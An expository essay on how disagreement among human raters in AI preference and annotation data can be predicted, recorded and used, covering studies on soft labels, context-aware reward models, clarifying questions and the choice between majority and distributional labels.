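If a language model could predict how raters' answers would split, a company might need far fewer raters. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions and the HelpSteer2 preferences. They gave models of various sizes the raters' guidelines and asked what percentage of people would choose an answer. This predicted the split much better than having a model answer ten times and counting its answers.

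Researchers compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 series models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models did in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons.

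In 85% of the 40 cases examined where the two kinds of model gave different predictions, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model considered people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one correct answer may encourage that assumption. The experiment used models from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model can also do well on the test of divided items by staying near 50%. Every item had a minority of at least a third, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 points. On HelpSteer2, when the prompt included no examples, all the models did worse than this constant guess. The reasoning models were off by an average of 24 points, and the chat models by 20 with step-by-step reasoning and 27 without it.

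Small models trained on thousands of human votes were off by only 9 to 11 points on the same items. But on a random sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, their predictions had almost no correlation with how much the raters disagreed (0.003 for one model and 0.020 for the other). They may have learned to answer near the middle. The language models' correlations averaged between 0.10 and 0.18, so none of these methods was good at identifying the preference pairs that people disagree about.

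Disagreement among models may be more informative than one model's estimate. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models and three doctoral students applied the same written rules to 100 texts in each of 14 political science tasks. The paper measures disagreement among the models as 2p(1 - p), where p is the share of models that put a text in the category. In the tasks with better human agreement, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. The higher figure is roughly what results when two of the 13 models dissent. The averages were similar in the other tasks (0.085 and 0.239).

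Unclear rules seem to cause part of the shared disagreement. When the researchers wrote more precise rules for one task, agreement among the students (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. The paper recommends having people review the texts on which models disagree. A company could likewise buy extra human votes for preference data only where several models disagree.

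Measuring disagreement among models would miss readings that all the models overlook. In Wang and Suresh's audit of legal questions, all seven models leaned towards American rules in English, whatever country their developers came from. If every model takes "football" to mean the same sport, their agreement doesn't show how people would divide. Generated labels can fail in the same way. The model-made labels for Pavlovic and colleagues' ambiguous digits poorly predicted which images people found uncertain, and networks trained on those labels did no better.

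### Training a language model on preserved votes

A reward model that recognises disagreement affects an assistant only when someone uses it in training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model directly on the share of raters who chose each label. The model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, has 7 billion parameters. It reads an item, reasons about it and writes a probability for each label. Its reward is higher the closer those probabilities are to the raters' shares.

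On ChaosNLI, the untrained model's average Jensen-Shannon distance from the share of raters choosing each label was 0.375. Training it to favour the majority label increased the distance to 0.477, although accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. Training on the shares reduced the distance to 0.192 and raised accuracy to 74%. If these distances are comparable with those of Nie and colleagues, training on the majority label left the model further from people's judgements than giving every label an equal share (0.30 to 0.38). Even the best result is well above the distance between two groups of 100 people (0.06 to 0.07).

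The full method also multiplies the reward by the entropy of the votes, to make items on which raters disagreed count for more. With this weighting, the distance fell slightly further, to 0.181, and accuracy reached 77%. The weighting may not be the cause, because the training formula subtracts the average reward of the model's attempts at each item and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Multiplying all the rewards for an item by the same number therefore has almost no effect, except when the raters were unanimous and every reward becomes zero.

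The trained model can mention several interpretations in its reasoning and still misjudge how popular they are. In one example, the premise was that economists had tired of clever analyses and turned to collecting data, and the hypothesis was that they had tired of both. The untrained model rated the hypothesis as certainly false. After training, the model wrote that there were several valid interpretations and gave "undecided" a probability of 50%, but only 17% of people chose that label.

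Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested labelling tasks, not open-ended requests. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) came closer to open-ended requests by training models to produce words. They used 2,687 text fragments, and for each fragment about 40 people had guessed the next word. To train the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct, they paired each fragment with every word people had guessed and repeated each pair as many times as people had guessed that word.

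Total variation distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Mistral's distance from the human guesses fell from 0.812 to 0.563 after training on the most popular word, and to 0.499 after training on all the guessed words. The distance between two groups of people was 0.443. For GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, training on all the words was barely better than training on the most popular one (0.550 against 0.556). Training on varied answers also made Mistral worse at factual questions that have only one right answer.

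An assistant trained this way on the football question would reproduce the raters' 60-40 split in its answers. If users divide in the same way, those answers would suit fewer of them than always giving the American date. It would be more useful for the assistant to use the split to decide when to ask which meaning the user intends or answer both ways. None of these experiments trains a model to do that.

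### What the shares leave out

A 60-40 split among raters gives the same soft-label target whatever caused the disagreement, so an assistant that predicted the split exactly still couldn't tell from it what to do. If the raters disagreed about which sport the request meant, the assistant could ask the user. If they all understood the request and 40% wanted a shorter answer, asking about the sport would be pointless. If 40% had overlooked a factual error, the assistant should follow the other 60%.

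A lopsided or unanimous vote can also hide differences in how raters read the request. All 100 football raters might approve of an answer that is true of both sports, even if they had different sports in mind. More raters would make the vote shares more precise but wouldn't show why anyone voted as they did. To learn that, a company would have to store more information with each vote, such as how the rater interpreted the request.

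## Recording which reading the rater had in mind

A vote for response A doesn't show which sport the rater had in mind, but the rating form could include a question about it. For example, each of the 100 football raters could tick "American football" or "soccer" before voting, though a few might then vote carelessly.

| Reading on the form | Votes for A | Votes for B | Best-fitting probability of A |
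|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| American football | 58 | 2 | 97% |
| Soccer | 2 | 38 | 5% |

The close vote now separates into two nearly unanimous judgements, one for each reading. The reading is no longer hidden context because the reward model receives it as an input, and the lowest average loss the model can reach falls from 0.673 to 0.167. The company can identify the four votes that contradict their raters' own readings as probable mistakes, which couldn't be found from a plain count. It also learns, separately from how good each response is, that 60% of raters had one sport in mind and 40% the other.

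### Votes on sentences with two meanings

Real votes can change in the same way. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had nine people judge each ambiguous sentence pair as true, false or undecided, the usual options. The same people then judged versions in which a linguist had rewritten the ambiguous sentence to have only one meaning.

| Premise and hypothesis | Original votes | Votes on each rewritten version |
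|---|---|---|
| "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car." The cat was not hit. | 7 undecided, 2 false | "I'm worried": 9 undecided. "I'm sorry to share": 9 false |
| In March, a couple plan to schedule their wedding for "next December". They plan it for next year. | 3 true, 2 undecided, 4 false | "December next year": 9 true. "The coming December": 9 false |
| "John and Anna are married." They are not a couple. | 5 undecided, 4 false | "Both married": 7 undecided, 2 true. "Married to each other": 9 false |

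Across the whole set, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Some disagreement remained, as in the last row, where two people took "both married" to mean married to other people.

Liu and colleagues searched for ambiguous sentences, and the linguists wrote each rewrite to lead to a different label. The experiment therefore shows how much stating the reading can reduce disagreement when ambiguity is the cause. It would reduce disagreement less in ordinary preference data, where raters also differ because of taste and carelessness.

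### Choosing a context, then judging within it

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reward models. The method has two steps, choosing a context for the request and then judging which response is better in that context. The context can be a reading of the request, the user's purpose or level of education, or anything else that might reverse the preference.

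They show that the error in a reward model's comparison of two responses is no larger than the sum of two parts:

error ≤ sum over z of p(z) |D(z) - D'(z)| + sum over z of |D'(z)| |p(z) - p'(z)|

Here z is a context, p(z) is the probability that the user has it in mind, and D(z) is how much better A is than B in that context. Primed symbols are the model's estimates. The first part is the error in judging responses once the context is known, and the second is the error in guessing the context.

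In the football case, if response A is better by 10 for the 60% of users who mean American football and worse by 10 for the 40% who mean soccer, it is better by 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A model that estimates these differences as 8 and -8, and the share of users who mean American football as 90%, will put A ahead by 0.9 × 8 - 0.1 × 8 = 6.4, an error of 4.4. The bound on this error is 2 for misjudging the responses plus 4.8 for misjudging which sport users mean, so most of the possible error comes from the second. If the model treats a single user who means soccer as meaning American football, its error is much larger, at 18, because it puts A ahead by 8 when A is behind by 10.

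The formula separates finding the context from judging the responses, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. If the context is only "the user wants to know when the season starts", it is easy to find, but judging the responses is as hard as before. If it is "the preferred response is A", judging is trivial and the difficulty is all in finding the context. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful contexts lie in between, and suggest that companies might do better to pay people to specify contexts than to rank responses to ambiguous requests. They did not test this suggestion.

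### Pairs whose preference reverses

The method needs reward models that use the context. To test whether they do, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which only the context shows which response is better. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two reasonable criteria and two good responses, so that the first criterion favoured one response and the second favoured the other. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts, and the other is discussion of the effect on the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a scenario for each criterion, such as a student preparing for a business competition, which implies the criterion without stating it.

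The same model then checked the items and removed those that failed, leaving 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Every test response is preferred in one context and rejected in the other, so a model that ignores the context scores about 50%.

| Model | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given | Agreement with people when told to reward bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 51% | 87% | 75% | 65% |
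| The same model after training on these data | 51% | 99% | 96% | 52% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 52% | 93% | 81% | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% | 39% |

The last column comes from a different test, which used real people's choices between chatbot responses. The model was told that the user was looking for bad examples and that poor responses should score higher, so a model that followed this instruction would match people's choices much less than half the time. The original Mistral model still matched them 65% of the time, down from 78% with no instruction. A sentence of context was not enough to override what it had learned in training about good responses.

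The trained model scored 99% and 96% partly because the same process produced its training and test items. On another team's dataset, which also pairs one request with different instructions, training raised its accuracy from 68% to 79%. Pitis and colleagues themselves checked the labels on 100 items of each kind and agreed with 97% and 95% of them. Most of the contexts concern what the user wants emphasised rather than what a word like "pineapple" means, so these data test whether a model can use a stated reading but provide little evidence about where readings come from.

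Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context for each of 1,000 real comparisons of chatbot responses. When GPT-4 saw only the request and the two responses, its guesses raised the trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When it also saw which response the person had preferred, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of those contexts may have matched what the person had in mind, but others may have just described the winning response, which amounts to telling the model "preferred response is A".

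Past choices can sometimes substitute for a stated context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer simulated users' profiles from their earlier preferences. With profiles inferred from 32 preferences, the trained model averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the true one. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* gives the reward model the example preferences directly, without a written profile. With enough examples, the model followed reversed standards, such as a preference for dishonest responses, with up to 89% accuracy. A person's taste carries over from one request to the next more reliably than their reading of a request does, though someone who has chosen the NFL answer before probably means the NFL again.

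Stating the context has helped less in harder tests. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which covers values and style but not meaning, found that describing the user raised reward models' accuracy by about 12%. The best result was still more than 25% below the benchmark's upper reference level.

### Giving raters the user's situation

Malaviya and colleagues gave raters the context as follow-up questions with answers. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" might come with "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." Three language models wrote the questions for 1,881 requests, about nine per request, and GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers.

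Pairs of models then responded to the requests under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, both did. For each pair of models in each condition, three people rated each of 100 items, and five language models rated all the requests. The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched the most common judgement of the same item.

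| Models compared | People: no context | People: raters see it | People: both see it | AI judges: no context | AI judges: raters see it | AI judges: both see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 78.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

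Agreement rose every time, by roughly 3 to 11 points among the AI judges and 3 to 9 among people, but only the largest human increase was statistically significant. With or without context, the human raters' agreement was not far above chance. Three people choosing at random between A, B and a tie would score 63% on this measure, and 75% if they never chose a tie.

Context increased agreement more when one response satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other. In those cases, human agreement was 77 to 83%. Malaviya and colleagues report this as a gain of 9 to 15 points, but they compare it with the AI judges' agreement. Compared with human agreement without context, the gain is 11 to 13 points.

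The rating form may account for part of the effect. People who saw the context had to mark whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before giving an overall preference. A checklist can increase agreement even among raters who already understood the request the same way. People and AI judges also mentioned surface features such as style and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often in their reasons when they had context.

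Context also changed which model raters preferred. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both raters and models had it, they preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. But the responses had changed too, so this mostly shows that GPT-4o made better use of the context. In a cleaner comparison, the responses stayed the same and only the raters got context. The AI judges' favourite then changed for all three pairs of models, while the human raters' favourite never did.

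### Why a stated intention differs from a longer text

These increases came with follow-up answers that addressed the points on which a good response depended. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment seems to conflict with this result, because people disagreed more after reading a whole paragraph than after reading a sentence, but the paragraph was only the text that happened to surround the sentence.

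Suppose the user who asked about the football season had added, "I've just moved from Leeds to Ohio and I'm missing the games." Some raters would conclude that the user misses English soccer, and others that a newcomer to Ohio wants to know about the local sport, so the raters would have a new thing to disagree about. If the user had added the shorter "I mean the NFL" instead, they would not have to infer the sport.

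That explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments also differed in tasks, texts and measures. A direct test would add the same number of words to each request, giving one group of raters background and another a statement of intent. The modest gains with human raters suggest that follow-up answers can also introduce problems. Nine answers are a lot to weigh, and two raters who agree about what the user wants may still disagree about whether a long answer counts as "a brief overview".

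### Judging a clarifying question by its result

Zhang, Knox and Choi get the reading from the rater's reply to a clarifying question. They call the method double-turn preferences because the rater answers the question and sees the assistant's next response before judging. They suspect that raters prefer presumptuous answers because the benefit of a question comes later, and this method removes that reason.

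In their experiments, the researchers used a language model to simulate the raters. Each simulated user wanted one particular answer to a question from AmbigNQ or a related dataset. The researchers scored both clarifying questions and direct answers by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. If the two tied, the direct answer won, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needlessly. The researchers used these scores to make preference pairs and trained three small models on them with DPO.

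The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the expected answers that the model gives).

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, several sampled | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Clarifying questions, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Clarifying questions, ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
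| Clarifying questions, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat the ordinary reward model, which had learned from judgements of single turns, by 4 to 6 points. Better handling of ambiguity cannot explain all of the gain, because it was about 7 points on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was nothing to clarify, and 3 to 5 points on ambiguous ones.

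The simulated users are the most likely source. Each one had the intended answer, and the researchers discarded replies that contained it but could not remove every hint. A real user who asks when the season starts doesn't know the date and can only say which sport they mean. Zhang, Knox and Choi interpret the result more favourably, as evidence that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers even when the request is clear.

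The models in the last three rows always ask a question. When the researchers let a model choose whether to ask, it asked about 56 to 61% of the time after double-turn training, and F1 was only 24.3 to 29.1. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices. It did better at choosing to answer directly when it could get an unambiguous question right (61.9% against 55.4%). It had apparently learned more about when asking would help than about which questions are ambiguous.

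### Listing the readings in one response

An assistant can avoid the extra turn by listing every plausible reading of the request and answering each one. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do this with reinforcement learning. The training data contain only the accepted answers to each question, so the model has to write the readings itself. A team can get those answers from annotators who disagreed.

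If a question has several accepted answers, the reward is recall, the share of accepted answers that the response includes. If it has just one, the reward is precision, the share of the response's answers that are right. For the football question, a response with the NFL and soccer dates gets the full reward, and adding a date for Australian rules would not lower it. For a question with a single answer, adding two extra answers to the right one cuts the reward to a third.

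Saparina and Lapata tested the model on questions about a passage, asked partway through a conversation, and on requests to search a database. One such request was "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. A response had full coverage if it included every accepted answer.

| Test and training | Ambiguous: recall | Ambiguous: precision | Ambiguous: full coverage | Clear: recall | Clear: precision |
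|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, prompted only | 62% | 43% | 46% | 78% | 41% |
| Conversation, imitation | 48% | 70% | 20% | 78% | 71% |
| Conversation, reinforcement learning | 78% | 54% | 61% | 91% | 41% |
| Database, prompted only | 23% | 31% | 4% | 22% | 19% |
| Database, imitation | 69% | 76% | 59% | 78% | 75% |
| Database, reinforcement learning | 82% | 78% | 74% | 89% | 75% |

The method works well for database requests, where a program can check each answer by running it. In conversation, it finds more of the accepted answers but also finds ambiguity where there is none. Precision of 41% on clear questions implies that the model typically gave two or more answers where one would do. The training mix probably contributed to this, since Saparina and Lapata repeated ambiguous examples until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. They argue that extra readings are better than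 a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake, but most people would find them a nuisance when asking about kick-off times.

Three people also checked 172 of the readings against the answers paired with them and judged that about nine in ten fitted. This shows that the readings explain the answers, but the check didn't cover whether any user would have meant them.

### Asking when the user's patience is limited

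Asking and listing both take the user's time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best expected result after the user replies, minus the best expected result without asking. In the football case, the matching answer was worth 10 to each user and response C, with both dates, was worth 8. Asking first raises the expected result from 8 to 10, so the question is worth 2, minus the effort of replying. If 95% of users meant the NFL, response A alone would average 9.5 and the question would be worth only 0.5.

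To train an assistant on this principle, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. It was rewarded according to the share of missing details it recovered. When it could ask one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. When it could ask none, the share stayed at about 14%, so the improvement came from asking questions.

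They then tested the trained assistant on 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions for as long as they wished. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per round on average and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. The image's measured similarity to the photograph also increased about twice as much. The questions and answers were longer with the trained assistant, so people read and wrote more words in total.

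This is better evidence than a simulation alone, but the task was easy for users. Participants had the target in front of them and could look up the answer to any question. The assistant asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped, so the study didn't test whether it could choose the right times to question real people.

### Readings that raters do not notice

None of these projects asked the people who rate ordinary preference pairs how they had read each request. Adding a box to the form is not enough, because a rater may not realize that the request could be read another way. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population, and found that people strongly tend to believe that others share their own. Users make the same assumption about their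 requests. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes experiments by Keysar in which people who knew what a speaker intended by an ambiguous remark were more likely to expect the listener to perceive that intention.

People recognise possible readings much better when someone shows them the alternatives. Between two rounds of labelling, Liu and colleagues gave raters a list of possible interpretations of each ambiguous sentence, and raters accepted the genuine ones 96.7% of the time. Offering raters "American football" and "soccer" as options should therefore work better than asking them whether the request was unclear. But the raters also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were sentences that a program had translated into Yoruba and back. Some decoys may have been fair paraphrases. Even so, a rater can accept a reading as possible without having had it in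 mind.

The timing of the question also matters. If raters see a list of possible readings before they vote, they learn of meanings they might have missed, which improves the label but spoils the record of how people read the request unprompted. If they see the list after voting, they may pick whichever reading justifies their choice, as GPT-4 could when it saw the preferred response. A team could have raters restate the request in their own words before seeing any response. That might work for the PostgreSQL request, but for the football question, many would write "The user wants to know when the football season starts", which is still ambiguous.

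### Contexts and users that models invent

In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the list of readings. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that human judges considered GPT-4's attempts to separate the meanings of an ambiguous sentence correct 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the linguists' versions. Newer models are surely better, but a model can still leave out a reading that goes against its own defaults. If it always takes "football" to mean one sport, the form it writes won't include the other. Malaviya and colleagues had people check a sample of their follow-up questions, and the majority considered about 76% of them important, but this kind of check doesn't show whether a question is missing from the list.

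Simulated users raise a similar doubt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human behaviour and feedback, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The people were also playing assigned roles, so actual customers might differ from the simulators even more. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and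 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

An assistant trained on such users may learn to ask questions that only a simulator can answer. A simulated user with a target date will correctly choose whether "the season" includes preseason games, while a newcomer to the sport may not know the difference. The simulated users of Pranav M R and colleagues also differed from real people in how many questions they received. When the assistants could decide how much to ask, the trained one asked simulated users more questions than the untrained one did, whereas real participants answered fewer. The training still helped those participants, so an assistant can learn from a simulator which questions are useful even if the simulator doesn't predict how long people will keep answering.

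## Arguments for training on one label and for keeping many

A company with 60 votes for the American football answer and 40 for the soccer answer can train on the majority's choice or on all 100 votes. Researchers faced a related choice when deciding how to define natural language inference, long before anyone trained assistants on preferences.

### Strict definitions and natural readings

The first large inference datasets used an informal definition, under which a text implies a hypothesis if a typical reader would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount the argument that followed. In 2005, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch asked for a more precise definition that would limit how much world knowledge raters could use and separate what a sentence strictly implies from what its speaker only suggests. Christopher Manning replied in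 2006 that the task should feel natural to people with no training, and that programs should learn the conclusions people draw in practice, including those drawn from what a speaker only suggests.

Under a strict definition, the MNLI item about papyrus on sale in Cairo is undecided, but Manning would have kept the judgement of the three raters who took "some" to mean "not all" and answered "false".

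The field never formally settled the question, but SNLI and MNLI used the natural approach, with few rules for raters, and then reduced the raters' judgements to a majority label. Following Manning's position therefore doesn't by itself require keeping many labels, but it makes disagreement more likely because raters who aren't given a rule have to supply their own.

Manning later helped to compare natural judgements with strict ones. In the FactBank project, trained annotators had marked whether events in news stories happened, using only the wording and ignoring how reliable the source was. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) asked ten untrained readers to judge each of 642 FactBank sentences by their own natural reading. If a newspaper reports that a company "said that its chairman resigned", the word "said" leaves open whether the chairman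 resigned, but most readers will believe it. Kappa among these readers was 0.53 on the seven-point scale, and 0.66 when the scale was reduced to yes, no and unknown. The sample deliberately included many events that FactBank marked as only probable or possible, so the lower figures partly reflect harder sentences. *Did It Happen?*, the paper reporting these results, recommended modelling the judgements as distributions.

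In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues later proposed a definition between the two positions: a text implies a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring it. By this definition, the 24 people who concluded that Jahangir had been prime minister would be wrong even if there had been 80 of them, because an inference can be common without being justified.

### Rules for raters or a survey of raters

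In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that every project has to choose how to handle this disagreement. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view stated in the guidelines, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. They don't consider either approach better in general, but they object to projects that choose neither, because the resulting labels neither reflect one view consistently nor measure the range of views.

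In one experiment, 60 people labeled 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty followed their personal feelings, 20 followed detailed guidelines, and 20 had only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 for the first group, 0.78 for the second and 0.15 for the third. Detailed rules can evidently increase agreement, while a brief instruction may not. However, the task concerned values rather than the meaning of a request, and high agreement shows only that people applied the same rule.

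Preference data for assistants often mix the two approaches. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases, which is prescriptive. But it also told them to infer what each user intended, which left the interpretation of the request to the rater.

### The case for one label

One argument for training on a single label is that an assistant has to send one response. An argument for keeping many labels is that the best response to a 60-40 split among raters depends on how serious a mistake would be, and a single label leads to the same choice however serious it is. A guess about the football season may be fine in casual conversation but unacceptable when the assistant is about to buy a nonrefundable ticket.

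Consistent behaviour is also easier to check. If a company's rule is that "football" means soccer, a tester can write 50 questions and count the violations, and critics can read the rule and dispute it. Majority votes lack this advantage because they produce labels without a rule. Raters might favour soccer in a question about the season and American football in a question about tackling, and nobody could say which behaviour the company had intended. A policy of asking the user what they mean whenever a guess is too risky could be tested just as well as a fixed reading.

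A company can also decide in its guidelines how ambiguous requests should be read before rating begins. This works well when the company is entitled to decide what the words mean, as with a term in its own content policy. But a rule that "football" means soccer changes the raters' votes without changing what an American user meant. Guidelines also cannot list every ambiguous word. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive guidelines leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that most projects lose track of which guideline a rater applied to which item, and proposes recording it. A company that did so could at least distinguish labels that follow its rule from labels that reflect how raters understood the request.

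Finally, repeated labels cost money. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid $0.30 for 20 judgements, so 50 ratings of one sentence pair cost $0.75, and all 500 pairs cost about $375 before fees. Comparing two long responses takes far more time than moving a slider. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of people's views would take dozens or hundreds of raters per item. Cost is a good reason to collect fewer votes, but not to discard votes the company has already paid for. A company could also buy two or three votes on every item and more only where those conflict, although it would miss some readings that none of the first raters had in mind.

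### The case for many

People who favour keeping all the votes point out that new raters split in the same way when they judge the same sentences. A label that keeps only the most common answer therefore leaves out part of how people understand the text. But many people can overlook the same word, so a minority reading that recurs may still be a mistake. A recurring split is worth investigating before discarding the minority votes.

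Keeping the votes also postpones the decision, so that someone who later knows the user's situation and how much harm a mistake would do can choose better than someone who sees only the request. In practice, though, later steps seldom use the votes this way. Training can turn a 60-40 vote into an assistant that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, and reward models trained on every vote still failed to identify response pairs on which raters strongly disagreed.

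The last argument is that nobody can work out how the raters split from the majority label alone, since 51-49 and 99-1 votes leave the same label. A company could hire new raters, but it would pay for the labeling twice, and the new raters may come from a different population. This argument supports storing the individual votes more clearly than it supports training on them, because a company could train on majority labels today and return to the stored votes if a better method appeared.

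### What a rater's vote is for

How to combine votes also depends on why the company asked for them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision gives the company a reason to act because of whom they represent, even if the decision is incorrect.

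Coyne's four worked examples cover style, political controversy, offensiveness and factual accuracy. None is about the meaning of a request, but the roles still lead to different treatments of the football vote.

| Role of the raters | Whom to hire | What the 60-40 vote shows | How to combine the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Some raters misjudged what the designers want | One label, which the designers can overrule |
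| Evidence about what this user meant | People who understand users like this one | Weak evidence for American football | One label, if each rater is right more often than not |
| Evidence about how people use the word | A representative sample of users | An estimate of how users divide | Keep the shares |
| Authority to choose a default | A random or representative panel | A narrow decision for American football | Majority rule, unless fairness requires something else |

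OpenAI's early work mostly fits the first row. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they favoured applicants who agreed with their judgements. If the designers have decided that "football" means soccer, the 60 votes for response A are errors and the company can ignore them. But designers may just want the assistant to do what the user meant, and Coyne allows for designers who prefer to follow an outside standard like this. The company should then choose raters for their ability to judge what users mean, and agreement with the designers becomes a poor test of that ability.

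The second row relies on an argument associated with the Marquis de Condorcet. If each rater is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right as the panel grows. But if this user meant soccer, each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

A panel of raters has more authority to choose a default than to settle what someone meant. It could legitimately decide that the assistant should take "football" to mean American football unless told otherwise, but its vote can't change what a user who meant soccer was asking. Majority rule is also easier to accept when the people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but users from a country whose meanings are usually in the minority might lose on word after word.

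Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and handling each one in the way that suits it. For a request with two readings, that could mean surveying users about what the words mean, letting the designers decide the tone, and asking experts whether the dates are correct. A single vote for A or B combines all three judgments. Coyne also suggests that vague instructions leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion, which may explain some of the low agreement in published datasets.

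### When asking is worth its cost

A simple rule shows what an assistant could do with the shares. It should ask which meaning the user intends when

cost of asking < chance of a wrong reading × cost of a wrong reading.

Suppose a clarifying question takes the user 1 unit of effort and an answer about the wrong sport wastes 10. If 60% of users mean American football and 40% mean soccer, answering about American football wastes 0.4 × 10 = 4 units on average, so the assistant should ask. If the split is 98-2, answering wastes only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units on average, so it should answer. With these numbers, asking is better whenever the chance of a wrong reading is above 10%.

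| Policy | Cost at 60-40 | Cost at 98-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the majority's reading | 4 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Always ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the rule | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two requests have the same majority label, so an assistant that has only majority labels must treat them alike. If the requests are equally common, its best option is to ask every time, for an average penalty of 1. Knowing how raters split on each request reduces the average to 0.6.

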